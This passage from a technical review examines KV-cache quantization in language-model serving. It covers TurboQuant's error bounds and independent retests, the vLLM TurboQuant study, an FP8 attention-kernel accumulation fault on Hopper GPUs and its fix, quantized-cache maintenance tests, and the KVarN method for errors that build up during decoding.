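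The format they tested also differs from the one in the theorem. They split each vector's channels into outliers and others, then ran a separate copy of TurboQuant on each group, with more bits for the outliers. The 2.5-bit setting had 32 outlier channels at 3 bits and 96 others at 2 bits, while the 3.5-bit setting used a different ratio. Their printed sum for the 2.5-bit setting, (32 × 3 + 96 × 2) / 128, comes to 2.25, not 2.5. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, get 2.5 by also counting two 16-bit scaling factors per key. They add that the TurboQuant paper does not specify whether its cache tests used QJL. Gao and several colleagues developed RaBitQ, a rival method that also begins with a random rotation.

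Google's March 2026 announcement made stronger claims. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) promised "zero accuracy loss", a 3-bit cache with no compromise in accuracy, and a cache at least six times smaller on needle tests. A 3-bit cache can be at most 5.3 times smaller than a 16-bit one, so the sixfold figure must refer to fewer bits or a larger baseline. The announcement lists five benchmarks, all for long inputs, and none requires the model to write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

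### What a bound on average error leaves open

The theorem limits the error of a single vector relative to its length, averaged over the random rotations. The effect on attention also depends on the lengths of the queries and keys. For given lengths, a query q and a key k produce their largest score, M = ‖q‖‖k‖ / √d, when they point in the same direction. According to the table, the score error from a 3-bit cache with QJL has a standard deviation of √(0.18 / d) · M, or 0.0375 M for 128 channels. If M is 20, the standard deviation is 0.75, and an error of that size multiplies or divides a token's unnormalized attention weight by 2.1.

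An average also doesn't show which tokens have the largest errors. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, about one token in 32,000 would have a score at least four standard deviations too high, which in this example would multiply its weight by 20 or more. A text of 4,000 tokens would usually contain no such token, but one of 256,000 tokens would contain about eight. Any of them could draw attention away from the passage the model needs.

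The theorem alone allows even more of these tokens. As Gao and colleagues point out, it limits only the variance of the dot-product error. By Chebyshev's inequality, this guarantees only that at most one error in 16 exceeds four standard deviations. In practice, TurboQuant's errors are probably far closer to a normal distribution than to this worst case. RaBitQ has a stronger guarantee, because keeping errors below a given size with probability at least 1 − δ requires its bit width to grow only in proportion to log log(1/δ), compared with log(1/δ) under TurboQuant's bound.

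The theorem takes each vector as given, so it does not cover how errors build up from layer to layer or cancel each other. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* notes that value errors sometimes offset key errors in the attention output, which can make a poor key format look competitive. The theorem also does not account for how close the model was to choosing a different token.

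Similar reasoning helps explain why several later implementations leave out QJL. Without QJL, a 3-bit cache shrinks every dot product by about 3%, which flattens attention slightly. Adding QJL corrects this, but it takes one bit from the rounding and makes the variance of the random error roughly six times as large. These errors don't simply average out, because the softmax is exponential. A normally distributed score error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.75 raises the expected unnormalized weight by 32%. *OScaR* (2026) left QJL out of its tests of TurboQuant because it made performance worse.

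In *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026) also found QJL to be the weak part. Several of them had developed EDEN, an earlier method that rotates and rounds in the same way but also rescales the result. An unbiased 2-bit EDEN estimated dot products more accurately than 3-bit TurboQuant with QJL. TurboQuant without QJL is EDEN with the scale fixed at 1. With 128 channels, the best scale would lower its squared error by only 0.1 to 2.3%.

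### The vLLM study

In May 2026, Kurtić, Goin and Marques of Red Hat published *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, which reports much more demanding tests of the version built into vLLM. They noted that most earlier results came from small models and short texts.

The vLLM version differs from the published algorithm. It omits QJL and can give keys and values different numbers of bits. Three of its four variants use "norm correction" (the "nc" in their names), which restores the length a vector loses in rounding. vLLM also leaves the first two and last two layers in 16 bits. In a 48-layer model, that alone raises the average of a 3-bit cache to 4.1 bits. According to *AnchorKV* (2026), earlier open-source implementations had skipped the same four layers to match the published scores.

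For retrieval, Kurtić and colleagues used MRCR, a benchmark from OpenAI. Each test is a long conversation with several almost identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. Several passages match the topic, so the model has to tell them apart. The team ran the benchmark five times and combined the scores at different conversation lengths into one figure, the area under the curve.

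The reasoning tests covered mathematics (AIME25 and MATH500), science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench-v6). AIME25 and LiveCodeBench were run ten times each and the other two five times each, all with the sampling settings that the models' makers recommend.

The table shows results for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one for instructions and one that reasons at length.

| Cache | Key bits | Value bits | MRCR up to 256k tokens | Reasoning |
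|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 baseline | 16 | 16 | 45.8% | – |
| FP8 | 8 | 8 | 43.1% | over 98% of baseline |
| k8v4 | 8 | 4 | 43.0% | over 98% of baseline |
| 4bit-nc | 4 | 4 | 42.3% | 96% of baseline |
| k3v4-nc | 3 | 4 | 33.5% | falls by about 20 points |
| 3bit-nc | 3 | 3 | 31.2% | falls by about 20 points |

On MRCR, the baseline, FP8 and k8v4 scored within a standard deviation of each other, so the study does not establish that FP8 or k8v4 lowers the score. The 3-bit cache scored almost a third below the baseline, with most of the loss at lengths of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Reducing the keys from 4 to 3 bits lowered the score by 8.8 points, and then reducing the values as well lowered it by another 2.3. This fits the finding by Hariri and colleagues that keys need more bits than values.

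Llama-3.3-70B showed a smaller loss on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The k8v4 and 4-bit variants scored about 52%, the 3-bit variant 50.3% and k3v4 48.6%. The 3-bit variant probably beat k3v4 by chance, since its cache is smaller, and differences of one or two points mean little here. But at 64,000 tokens, the low-bit variants fell up to 8 points behind. The researchers could not test this model at its maximum of 128,000 tokens, where even the baseline scored below 10%.

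Kurtić and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as the text gets longer. Rounding can also raise the scores of irrelevant tokens by chance, and a longer text contains more of these tokens. This would produce the same pattern, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Qwen3-30B's large reasoning losses were on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench. On MATH500, which is easier, the model lost only about 4 points with the same low-bit caches, so a team that tested on MATH500 alone might have accepted those caches. The losses on the harder tests are much too large to be noise. If scores varied between runs by the 6.9 points that Yun and colleagues found on AIME24, an average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

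The fourth model, MiniMax-M2.7, has more than 200 billion parameters. Its scores fell by up to 8 points with the low-bit variants, again mainly on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-30B lost more, but the two models differ in more than size, so size may not be the reason for the gap.

Kurtić and colleagues recommend FP8 as the default and the 4-bit variant only where memory is scarce. The TurboQuant variants also reduced generation throughput to between 66% and 80% of the baseline, because vLLM has to convert the cache back to BF16 before computing attention.

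### Shorter tests and a direct comparison with KIVI

Short tests on small models had shown little sign of these losses. *TurboAngle* (2026) measured perplexity on passages of 1,024 tokens with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, TurboQuant raised perplexity by 0.015 at 4 bits and by 0.12 at 3 bits. In passages this short, the model never attends to more than about a thousand tokens.

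Perplexity did reveal a problem on another model. *RateQuant* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 9.95 for Qwen3-8B with 4-bit TurboQuant, 10.92 at 3 bits and 11.82 at 2.5 bits. The paper's other figures imply a baseline of about 9.5, so the 3-bit cache raised perplexity by around 15%. Results were nearly the same across three random seeds.

In *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, Agrawal and Mayer (2026) tested both TurboQuant and KIVI on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used six LongBench tasks and an independent developer's implementation of TurboQuant. The implementation's 3-bit setting gave 32 outlier channels a fourth bit, for an average of 3.25 bits. The table averages the five tasks with short answers and lists the summarization task separately. The memory figures are typical values for Llama.

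| Cache | Memory saving | Llama, five tasks | Llama, summaries | Mistral, five tasks | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 58.3 | 27.2 | 52.9 | 26.4 |
| KIVI 4-bit | 3.2× | 58.9 | 27.0 | 54.3 | 27.7 |
| TurboQuant 4-bit | 3.8× | 58.1 | 16.2 | 52.5 | 16.0 |
| TurboQuant 3-bit | 4.3× | 55.5 | 16.4 | 51.8 | 15.9 |
| KIVI 2-bit | 5.3× | 57.8 | 27.0 | 53.7 | 27.0 |

On the five short-answer tasks, 2-bit KIVI scored higher than 3-bit TurboQuant on both models and used less memory. This is the opposite of the ranking in the original paper. Much of the difference on Llama came from TriviaQA, where 3-bit TurboQuant scored 84.8 against 91.7 for the baseline. At 4 bits, TurboQuant's average was within half a point of the baseline's on both models.

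The summarization scores look much worse, and Agrawal and Mayer attribute this to small errors that accumulate over the whole text. That explanation is doubtful, because the extra bit cuts the squared error by about 70% and should have raised the scores, yet they were equally low at 3 and 4 bits. Zandieh and colleagues also measured a loss of less than 2 points on summarization even at 2.5 bits. A fault in the implementation or test setup seems more likely. Agrawal and Mayer ran this task only once with TurboQuant because each run took three to four days.

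### Retesting the published code

Gao and colleagues tried to repeat the original cache tests with the code the TurboQuant team had released, but it did not run. The code depended on an unpublished component, never created the quantizer for values, and contained a line that skipped quantization during decoding. They repaired it and compared TurboQuant, without QJL, with RaBitQ in an otherwise identical cache. They also quote an email from Majid Daliri, one of TurboQuant's developers, confirming that the original speed comparison had run RaBitQ on a single processor core. This explains the slow times reported for RaBitQ in vector search but does not bear on cache quality.

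The needle-in-a-haystack retest used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in the original, and covered 15 text lengths and 10 positions for the hidden sentence. The score was the share of the expected words that appeared in the answer.

| Cache | Needle score | LongBench-E average |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.987 | 50.39 |
| TurboQuant, 3.5-bit keys | 0.962 | close to baseline |
| TurboQuant, 2.5-bit keys | 0.709 | 47.78 |
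| RaBitQ, 2.5-bit keys | 0.951 | 48.64 |

Gao and colleagues stored values in 2 bits at both settings, so the cache with 3.5-bit keys averaged about 2.75 bits per number, compared with about 4 in the original needle test. It still scored close to the baseline. With 2.5-bit keys, TurboQuant averaged 0.898 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 0.615 on longer ones. Gao and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, and the 2-bit values may be harsher than the original configuration. But they published their code, and the model still found the needle almost every time with RaBitQ, which used the same 2-bit values. The TurboQuant cache that reduced the needle score by 28% reduced the LongBench-E average by only 5%.

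## FP8 caches in vLLM: an accuracy loss caused by the kernel

Kurtić and colleagues recommended FP8 as vLLM's default cache format, but until November 2025 that option had a serious fault on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues described the fault in April 2026 in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*. On a retrieval test with 128,000-token prompts, FP8 lowered accuracy from 91% to 13%. The loss came from the kernel, the GPU program that computes attention, and not from storing the cache in 8 bits. Changing how the kernel adds numbers raised accuracy to 89% with the cache still in FP8.

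### The needle test

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester controls the length of the text and the position of the hidden fact, and can therefore easily see where a model starts to fail. The difficulty depends on the surrounding text. A sentence about an unrelated subject stands out in a collection of essays, so a model may find it even if its attention is rather inaccurate.

Kübler submitted the fix to vLLM as *Add two-level accumulation for SM90 FP8 FWD to mitigate long-context accuracy drops* (2025), with results from a harder version of the test, taken from RULER. Its haystack consists of sentences of the same form, each pairing a different word with a number, and the model has to give the number for one of the words. Kübler chose this version because it had shown the largest drops, so 13% is the worst case and not a typical one.

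Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 91.2% with the BF16 cache, 13.0% with the FP8 cache before the repair, and 89.2% with the FP8 cache after it. If the test had 500 prompts, which would fit these percentages, the remaining gap between BF16 and FP8 is ten answers and could be due to chance.

### Why a long sum goes wrong

An older version of vLLM's documentation described FP8 purely as a way to store the cache, with E4M3 typically reducing accuracy only minimally. The option later covered the attention arithmetic too. FlashAttention-3, the kernel that vLLM uses on Hopper, runs both of attention's matrix multiplications in FP8 during prefill as well as decoding, so quantization can affect the first token of the answer, unlike in KIVI.

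The two multiplications involve sums of very different lengths. A score q · k adds one product per channel, or 128 for this model, regardless of prompt length. The head's output, Σ_j p_j v_j, adds one product per token, or 128,000 in the needle test.

Hopper GPUs compute these sums in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the FP8 tensor cores add the products in FP32, a format with 23 fraction bits, but they actually keep only 13 of those bits. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this in *SageAttention2* by having the hardware add a known FP32 number to a product of zeros. The last 10 fraction bits of the number came back as zeros. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, measured the same 13 bits on the H100 and H200. They also found that the hardware adds 32 products at a time, lines them up with the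 largest term and cuts off every bit that falls outside the range.

The cut does the most damage when a sum contains one large term and many small ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of 5,000 attention weights of about 0.0001 each, which add up to 0.5. Suppose an earlier token has an unnormalized weight of 1, and every token has a value of 1 in some channel. The products and the weights both add up to 1.5, so the head's output in that channel should be exactly 1.

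With 13 fraction bits, the smallest number above 1 that the hardware can represent is 1 + 2^(−13), or about 1.00012. Each product of 0.0001 is smaller than that step, so the hardware drops it and the sum stays at 1. If the kernel adds up the weights separately in full precision, the output becomes 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. With 500 small weights instead of 5,000, it would be 1 / 1.05 = 0.95. The loss would also be smaller if the token with the large weight came last, because the small products would be added together first and most of their sum would be kept.

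The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described this problem in the multiplications used for training. It gives the precision as 14 bits, probably counting the leading 1. A later paper on the same model, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), calls for hardware makers to provide more precise accumulation. NVIDIA's newer B200 keeps 25 fraction bits, according to Khattak and Mikaitis, and Kübler and colleagues found that it needs no fix. A team that tested the FP8 option only on a B200 would not have seen the fault.

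### Two-level accumulation and its cost

The fix follows a method that Zhang and colleagues had used for attention. The kernel already processes the tokens in blocks, and the tensor core now starts a new sum for each block. The kernel then adds each block's sum to a running total in true FP32. With blocks of 64 tokens, the large weight in the example can make the sum lose only the 63 small products in its own block, which add up to about 0.006 instead of 0.5.

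Zhang and colleagues also describe an optional correction, which subtracts each channel's average from the values before the multiplication and adds it back to the output. This is exact because the attention weights add up to 1. It keeps the running sum small, but it helps only if the values in a channel fall mostly on one side of zero. They did not see this pattern in Llama-3.1, the model family in the needle test.

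Kübler's first version of the fix was supposed to update the FP32 total after every second block. The reviewer, Matthew Bonanni, noticed that the block counter restarted each time, so the setting did not work as intended. Kübler simplified the code to update the total after every block. Both versions scored 89.2% on the needle test, so the bug could not be found from the score, even though the score confirmed that accuracy had returned.

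In Kübler's benchmarks, the repair made the FP8 attention kernel about 5% slower in decoding for three of four head configurations and 13% slower for the fourth. The fourth configuration has four query heads sharing one set of keys and values, which is what each GPU handles when Llama-3.1-8B is split across eight GPUs. After the repair, FP8 was slower than BF16 from 5,000 tokens upward.

Prefill can slow down more, because the second set of sums takes up registers, the small, fast memory next to the GPU's arithmetic units. Kübler and colleagues tuned the kernel for heads with 64 or 128 channels. With Llama-3.1-8B, FP8 prefill is still slightly faster than BF16 on long prompts. Gemma-4-E2B has 256 channels per head, and the part of its prefill time that grows with the square of the prompt length is about 1.6 times as large with FP8 as with BF16. Users can compile the kernel without the repair,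 but Kübler and colleagues advise extensive accuracy tests first.

FP8 is still clearly faster in many cases. On an H100, after the repair and several unrelated speed improvements, each cached token adds 54% as much time to a Llama-3.1-8B decoding step with FP8 as with BF16. FP8 becomes faster overall than BF16 when the cache holds about 7,000 tokens.

### Checks that would have missed the fault

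The fix does not change the format or the rounding, so the same keys and values would have the same reconstruction error with the kernel that scored 13% as with the one that scored 89%.

Measuring the attention output would not necessarily have helped either, because many researchers simulate low-precision formats by rounding the numbers, converting them back to a more precise format and doing the arithmetic there. Zhang and colleagues did this with the video model CogVideoX. With the attention weights and values in E4M3, the simulated output had a cosine similarity of 99.44% to the full-precision output, compared with 99.45% when they left the weights and values in FP16. They saw a consistent loss of accuracy only when they ran the real GPU code, and that loss led them to the 13-bit sums. A suitable check would feed the same rounded inputs to the real kernel and to a high-precision calculation,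 so that any difference comes from the arithmetic.

The inputs would also have to be long. Kübler and colleagues report drastic errors when the sum has 100,000 terms or more. GSM8K and perplexity tests on 2,048-token passages use far shorter inputs.

Accuracy recovered when Kübler changed the summation and left the cache format alone, which is evidence that the kernel caused the loss. A low needle score alone could also come from a badly rounded cache.

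### Accuracy after the repair

Kübler and colleagues then tested the repaired option more widely. They used the same benchmarks, including MRCR for retrieval, and the same numbers of runs as the later TurboQuant study. They ran most models in two versions, one with BF16 weights and one with FP8 weights and activations. They set all scales to 1.0, without calibration.

| GPU | Model | Test | Result with FP8 |
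|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Llama-3.3-70B | MRCR up to 128k tokens | 97–98% of baseline score |
| Hopper | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MRCR up to 256k tokens | 94–98% of baseline score |
| Hopper | Qwen3.5-27B | MRCR up to 1M tokens | same as baseline |
| Hopper | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Four reasoning tests | at most 1–2 points lower |
| Hopper | Qwen3.5-27B | Four reasoning tests | at most 0.7 points difference |
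| B200 | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MRCR up to 256k tokens | 93–96% of baseline score |
| B200 | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Four reasoning tests | about 1 point difference or less |

The reasoning results are strong evidence that FP8 does little harm to long answers, because the models often wrote tens of thousands of tokens. The largest relative loss in accuracy was 3%, for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

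The effect on retrieval is less certain. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's lower score on Hopper was within the normal variation between runs. But this model scored below its baseline in all four comparisons, with both kinds of weights and on both GPUs, so a small real loss seems likely. The 13-bit sums can't explain all of it, since the B200 does not have them. None of these tests measured refusals, which other researchers examined.

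### Calibration and layer skipping

A scale of 1.0 means that vLLM converts each number to E4M3 without rescaling it first. The format's relative precision is worst near zero, where its levels are about 0.002 apart, so a value of 0.003 comes back as 0.0039, an error of 30%. Calibration can instead set the scale from the largest value in the tensor. If that value is 0.1, the scale can map it to 448, the format's maximum, and 0.003 then comes back as 0.0029, an error of about 3%.

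vLLM can estimate the scales from random tokens when it starts, or from a set of sample texts, which its documentation recommends. The example in the documentation uses 512 chats, each cut to at most 2,048 tokens. Calibration would not have repaired the accumulator fault. Multiplying all the values by the same factor makes the large and small products grow together, so the hardware would still drop the small ones.

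Kübler and colleagues expect calibrated scales to improve on their results, but they report no calibrated scores. They give Kimi-K2.5, which uses a different attention kernel, as an example of a model that may need calibration. Its MRCR scores were slightly lower with uncalibrated FP8 at every conversation length. The error bars overlapped, but lower scores at every length are less likely to be due to chance than lower scores at one or two.

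vLLM also lets users keep chosen layers in 16 bits. The usual candidates are sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The documentation calls these layers more sensitive to quantization, while Kübler and colleagues recommend skipping them for speed. In gpt-oss-20b the window is 128 tokens, so the cache for these layers stays small and FP8 saves little. Skipping them cut the time that each cached token adds to a decoding step from 80% to 71% of the BF16 figure. Kübler and colleagues did not measure what skipping does for accuracy.

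### Faults between one reading of the cache and the next

Serving software also changes the cache between generation steps. It copies and reorders rows when it handles several continuations of a prompt at once, removes tokens it no longer needs, and resets the cache before a new prompt. These operations only move or delete numbers in a 16-bit cache, but with a quantized cache the software may have to decode the numbers and round them again.

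*Testing Quantized KV-Cache Maintenance* (Huang and Wu, 2026) tested these operations, mainly in Hugging Face's Transformers library. In one experiment, Huang and Wu repeated the rows of a batch and then selected the originals, which should leave the cache unchanged. They compared this with a control that decoded and rounded the cache the same number of times without changing its shape. The starting caches came from 16 GSM8K questions, each with 64 tokens of generated answer. The table shows median drift, measured as the distance from the starting cache as a percentage of that cache's vector norm.

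| Model and format | Control, 1 cycle | Repeat and select, 1 cycle | Control, 16 cycles | Repeat and select, 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 0.16 | 1.34 | 0.22 | 7.45 |
| SmolLM3-3B, 4-bit | 0.18 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 11.82 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8-bit | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| SmolLM3-3B, 8-bit | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.49 |

The extra drift comes from how the quantizer, HQQ, groups numbers in one of its two settings. It takes numbers at regular intervals from the whole array, and the interval depends on the array's size. If an array holds eight numbers and each group has four, the first group contains numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7. Appending a copy of the array changes the first group to 1, 5, 1 and 5. Number 1 now shares its scale with different numbers, so it may round differently. On one question, Huang and Wu rearranged the copies so that each number stayed grouped with the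 same numbers as before, and the extra drift vanished. It was also absent in HQQ's other setting, which groups adjacent numbers.

The repeat-and-select procedure follows a code change proposed for the library that Hugging Face never adopted, so this was not a fault in a released product. The library's existing method for reordering rows only records the new order and applies it at the next update, without rounding anything again. It preserved the cache exactly in all 256 observations.

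The drift changed the model's top next token in only one of 768 observations, on a Qwen3 question after sixteen cycles at 4 bits. That ratio understates the risk, because only 128 of the observations combined repeating and selecting with the vulnerable setting. The probabilities also changed very unevenly. For Qwen3 at 4 bits after sixteen cycles, total variation (half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions) had a median of 0.002% but a maximum of 69%.

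### Exact-match checks

To test an operation separately from the original rounding, Huang and Wu filled an ordinary unquantized cache with the numbers decoded from the quantized one. They applied the operation to both caches and gave the model the same next token with each. The keys, values and logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) had to be identical.

Their trimming tests showed that even an exact match can come from a test of the wrong thing. In speculative decoding, software guesses several tokens ahead, lets the model check them and trims the wrong ones. If the guesses fill the buffer of unrounded recent tokens, the software rounds the buffer and encodes the older part of the cache again, and trimming the guesses afterwards does not undo this.

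Huang and Wu tested six model and quantizer combinations on one question. They used their own trimming routine because the library's could fail with an error. After trimming, every cache passed the exact-match check against its current contents. But all six had drifted by 0.5% to 10.8% from a copy saved before the guesses, and one produced a different top token. Restoring the saved copy removed the difference. Another program, llama.cpp, passed the comparison with the earlier state in all 18 trimming tests because it does not round the older tokens again.

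An earlier version of Huang and Wu's routine passed all six of their text-generation tests and then failed three tests that combined trimming with reordering.

For resets, they examined an older version of the library that left part of the previous prompt in the cache. They ran two models, each with an ordinary 16-bit cache and with a cache quantized by Hugging Face's Quanto. The results were the same for both models:

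| Cache after the faulty reset | Is its length zero? | Do the next six tokens match a new cache? | Do keys, values and logits match exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | No, fault found | Yes, fault missed | No, fault found |
| Quanto | Yes, fault missed | No, fault found | No, fault found |

The Quanto cache reported a length of zero but returned 27 positions for a new prompt of 17 tokens. Hugging Face's regression test checks both the length and the output, so it would also have found all four faults.

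### Why Huang and Wu claim no general harm

Huang and Wu also had the models continue their answers after the repeated rounding. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the control changed 122 of Qwen3's 128 continuations and the repeat-and-select procedure changed 121. The two procedures produced very different amounts of drift, so the number of changed texts is a poor measure of damage. Every answer that finished was correct, but none of Qwen3's continuations finished within the 512-token limit.

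With sampling and a limit of 4,096 tokens, SmolLM3 got one answer wrong after a single cycle of repeating and selecting. It had to calculate a yearly total for 50 working weeks. It answered 57,500 with the untouched cache and with the control, but 59,800 after the cycle, because it used 52 weeks. All three runs used the same random numbers for sampling. After sixteen cycles, the cache had drifted much more, but the model answered correctly again.

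Before this follow-up, Huang and Wu had decided to expand it into a study of answer quality only if they found such errors on two different questions, covering both models. They found one error on one question, so they stopped and reported it as a single counterexample, without estimating how often cache maintenance leads to wrong answers.

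## KVarN: errors that build up while a model reasons

In Huang and Wu's experiments, the cache drifted because the software rounded it repeatedly. Errors can also build up when the software rounds each number only once, because a model writing an answer computes every new key and value from what it reads in the cache. In *KVarN*, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests leave this effect out. They propose a test that includes it and takes little compute, and a 2-bit cache format that reduces it.

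### How an error reaches later keys and values

During prefill, a system like KIVI rounds only the stored copies of the vectors, so each one contains only the error from its own rounding, no matter how long the prompt is.

When the model decodes a new token, attention in the first layer reads rounded keys and values, so its output is slightly off. The second layer computes the token's key and value from that output, so both are already slightly wrong before the system rounds them, and rounding adds more error. Errors build up this way through to the last layer. The system stores these keys and values, and attention reads them again for every later token.

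Whether the total error keeps growing depends on how much of it carries over from one block of tokens to the next. Suppose each block adds a rounding error of 1 to a fixed fraction of the previous total. If the fraction is 0.5, the total levels off at 2. After 20 blocks, the total reaches 20 if the fraction is 1 and about 57 if it is 1.1. A real network has no single such fraction, so researchers have to measure the growth.

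The wording of the answer can change too, and each changed word becomes part of the model's input. *Mix-Quant* (2026), which rounds weights and activations, therefore uses 4-bit arithmetic only for the prompt and high precision for the answer.

### The pseudo-decode test

Having models write long answers takes a lot of computing time. Muller and colleagues put the cost of repeating their experiments at about 50 days on one GPU. Their cheaper test, which they call pseudo-decode, uses a fixed text:

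1. Split the text into blocks of b tokens.
2. Run the first block through the model in parallel.
3. Round its keys and values and write them to the cache.
4. Run the next block, whose tokens read the rounded cache and compute their own keys and values from the result.
5. Round those as well, and continue to the end of the text.

In the usual prefill test, every block computes its keys and values from exact numbers before any rounding, so any difference between the two tests on the same text comes from inherited error. The perplexity test in *WUSH-KV*, which feeds in 16 tokens at a time, works on the same principle.

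Muller and colleagues compared KIVI and KVarN on Qwen3-4B by measuring the error in the attention output, averaged over all layers. KVarN had the smaller error at every length in both tests. Its advantage grew as the text got longer, and grew more in pseudo-decode than in the other test.

The KVarN paper also reports a needle-in-a-haystack test run both ways, with texts of up to 31,129 tokens. The pseudo-decode version was much harder. In practice, a system would process such a text as a prompt, with exact numbers. The pseudo-decode version is closer to a model looking up something in a long text that it wrote itself.

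Running both versions matters because a loss that grows with length does not prove that errors accumulate. *D-Quant* tested a 2-bit KIVI cache on RULER, where nearly all the text is in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 8 points below its baseline at 4,000 tokens and 25 points below it at 128,000. A longer prompt contains more rounded keys, which can increase the loss even if errors in earlier keys don't affect later ones.

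Like any test with teacher forcing, pseudo-decode cannot measure what follows when the model picks a different word.

### Errors of length and errors of direction

Muller and colleagues split the squared error of a key into two parts. If K is the original key, K̂ the recovered one and θ the angle between them, then

‖K − K̂‖² = (‖K‖ − ‖K̂‖)² + 2 ‖K‖ ‖K̂‖ (1 − cos θ)

The first term is the magnitude error, which is zero if the recovered key has the same length as the original. The second is the direction error, which is zero if the two keys point in the same direction.

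For example, suppose quantization changes the key (3, 4) to (4.8, 3.6). The squared error is 1.8² + 0.4² = 3.4. The lengths are 5 and 6, so the magnitude error is (6 − 5)² = 1. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.96, so the direction error is 2 × 5 × 6 × 0.04 = 2.4.

Errors in a key's length and direction affect attention differently. If a key is 20% too long but has the right direction, its score is 20% larger for every query. A score of 10 becomes 12, which multiplies the token's unnormalized weight by 7.4. A direction error raises the score for some queries and lowers it for others.

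Low-bit rounding can easily change a key's length. KIVI gives each key channel one scale for a whole group of tokens. If every channel runs from −1 to 1, the four 2-bit levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. A key whose coordinates are all 0.1 or −0.1 then comes back with 0.33 or −0.33 in each place, which keeps its direction but makes it 3.3 times as long.

Muller and colleagues found that the largest errors are almost all in the keys, and that magnitude accounts for most of the largest key errors. On Llama-3.1-8B with KIVI's format, keys made up more than 98% of the worst 5% of errors.

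### The worst 5% of errors

To find out how much these large errors matter, Muller and colleagues restored the exact values of the 5% of entries in a quantized cache that had the largest errors. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the unquantized model. They repeated the test, restoring only the other 95%. Restoring the worst 5% reduced the KL divergence more, even though the other 95% contained more of the squared error.

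Squared error gives large errors extra weight, but evidently not enough, partly because the softmax exponentiates the scores. A single score error of 3 adds as much squared error as 36 errors of 0.5, but it can multiply one token's unnormalized weight by about 20. Each of the smaller errors changes a weight by a factor of at most 1.65, and they partly cancel if some are positive and others negative.

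Ruiz Williams found that mean squared error ranks damage to attention poorly. Muller and colleagues provide more direct evidence than a correlation because they changed the errors themselves and observed the effect on the model's predictions. However, their illustrative experiments used Qwen3-4B and Wikipedia text, and a lower KL divergence does not guarantee more correct answers.

*WUSH-KV*, from a different research group, reports a similar pattern. Its developers compared two ways of rounding the same transformed vectors. The one that clips the most extreme coordinates and can shift its grid to fit the data had a slightly higher average squared error but gave better end-to-end results. The developers attribute the better results partly to fewer rare, large errors.

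### How KVarN corrects the lengths

KVarN first applies a Hadamard transform to each token's key and value. This fixed rotation mixes the channels by adding and subtracting them, which spreads out large coordinates much as TurboQuant's random rotation does. In the researchers' measurements, rotation alone brought most tokens close to their correct length but did badly on very long and very short ones.

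The second step works on blocks of 128 tokens. KVarN divides each channel by its standard deviation across the tokens, then each token by its standard deviation across the channels. Rescaling the tokens changes the channels' standard deviations, so KVarN repeats the two operations (eight times in the speed test) until the standard deviations are nearly uniform across both channels and tokens. It then rounds the block to 2 bits as KIVI would. The cache stores an extra scale for the second dimension, and the system multiplies by it when reading the block back. Tokens with small values therefore no longer have to use a rounding grid sized for tokens with large ones.

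KVarN stores two 8-bit scales and one 16-bit zero point for each group of 128 numbers, which adds a quarter of a bit per number. The rescaling takes 1.9 milliseconds for every 128 tokens, compared with about 1,050 milliseconds to generate them. KVarN keeps the first 128 tokens and the most recent ones in 16 bits.

### Scores on mathematics problems

The main reasoning test was AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on AIME24 and MATH-500, with standard deviations over three runs.

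| Cache | Bits per number | AIME24 | Tokens per AIME24 answer | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 61.1 ± 3.1% | 12,477 | 82.6 ± 0.5% |
| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0 ± 1.1% | 12,408 | 79.2 ± 0.4% |
| QuaRot | 2.3 | 56.7 ± 3.3% | 12,732 | 78.9 ± 0.1% |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5 ± 6.9% | 12,794 | 77.8 ± 0.5% |
| TurboQuant | 4.6 | 48.9 ± 1.9% | 13,642 | 77.0 ± 0.9% |
| KVQuant | 2.4 | 40.0 ± 3.3% | 14,794 | 67.5 ± 1.5% |

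Three runs of 30 problems make 90 answers per cache, so each answer is worth 1.1 percentage points. The baseline got 55 right, KVarN 54, KIVI 50, TurboQuant 44 and KVQuant 36. The losses with TurboQuant and KVQuant are too large to be chance, but KVarN's lead over KIVI is four answers, and KIVI's score varied by more than that between runs.

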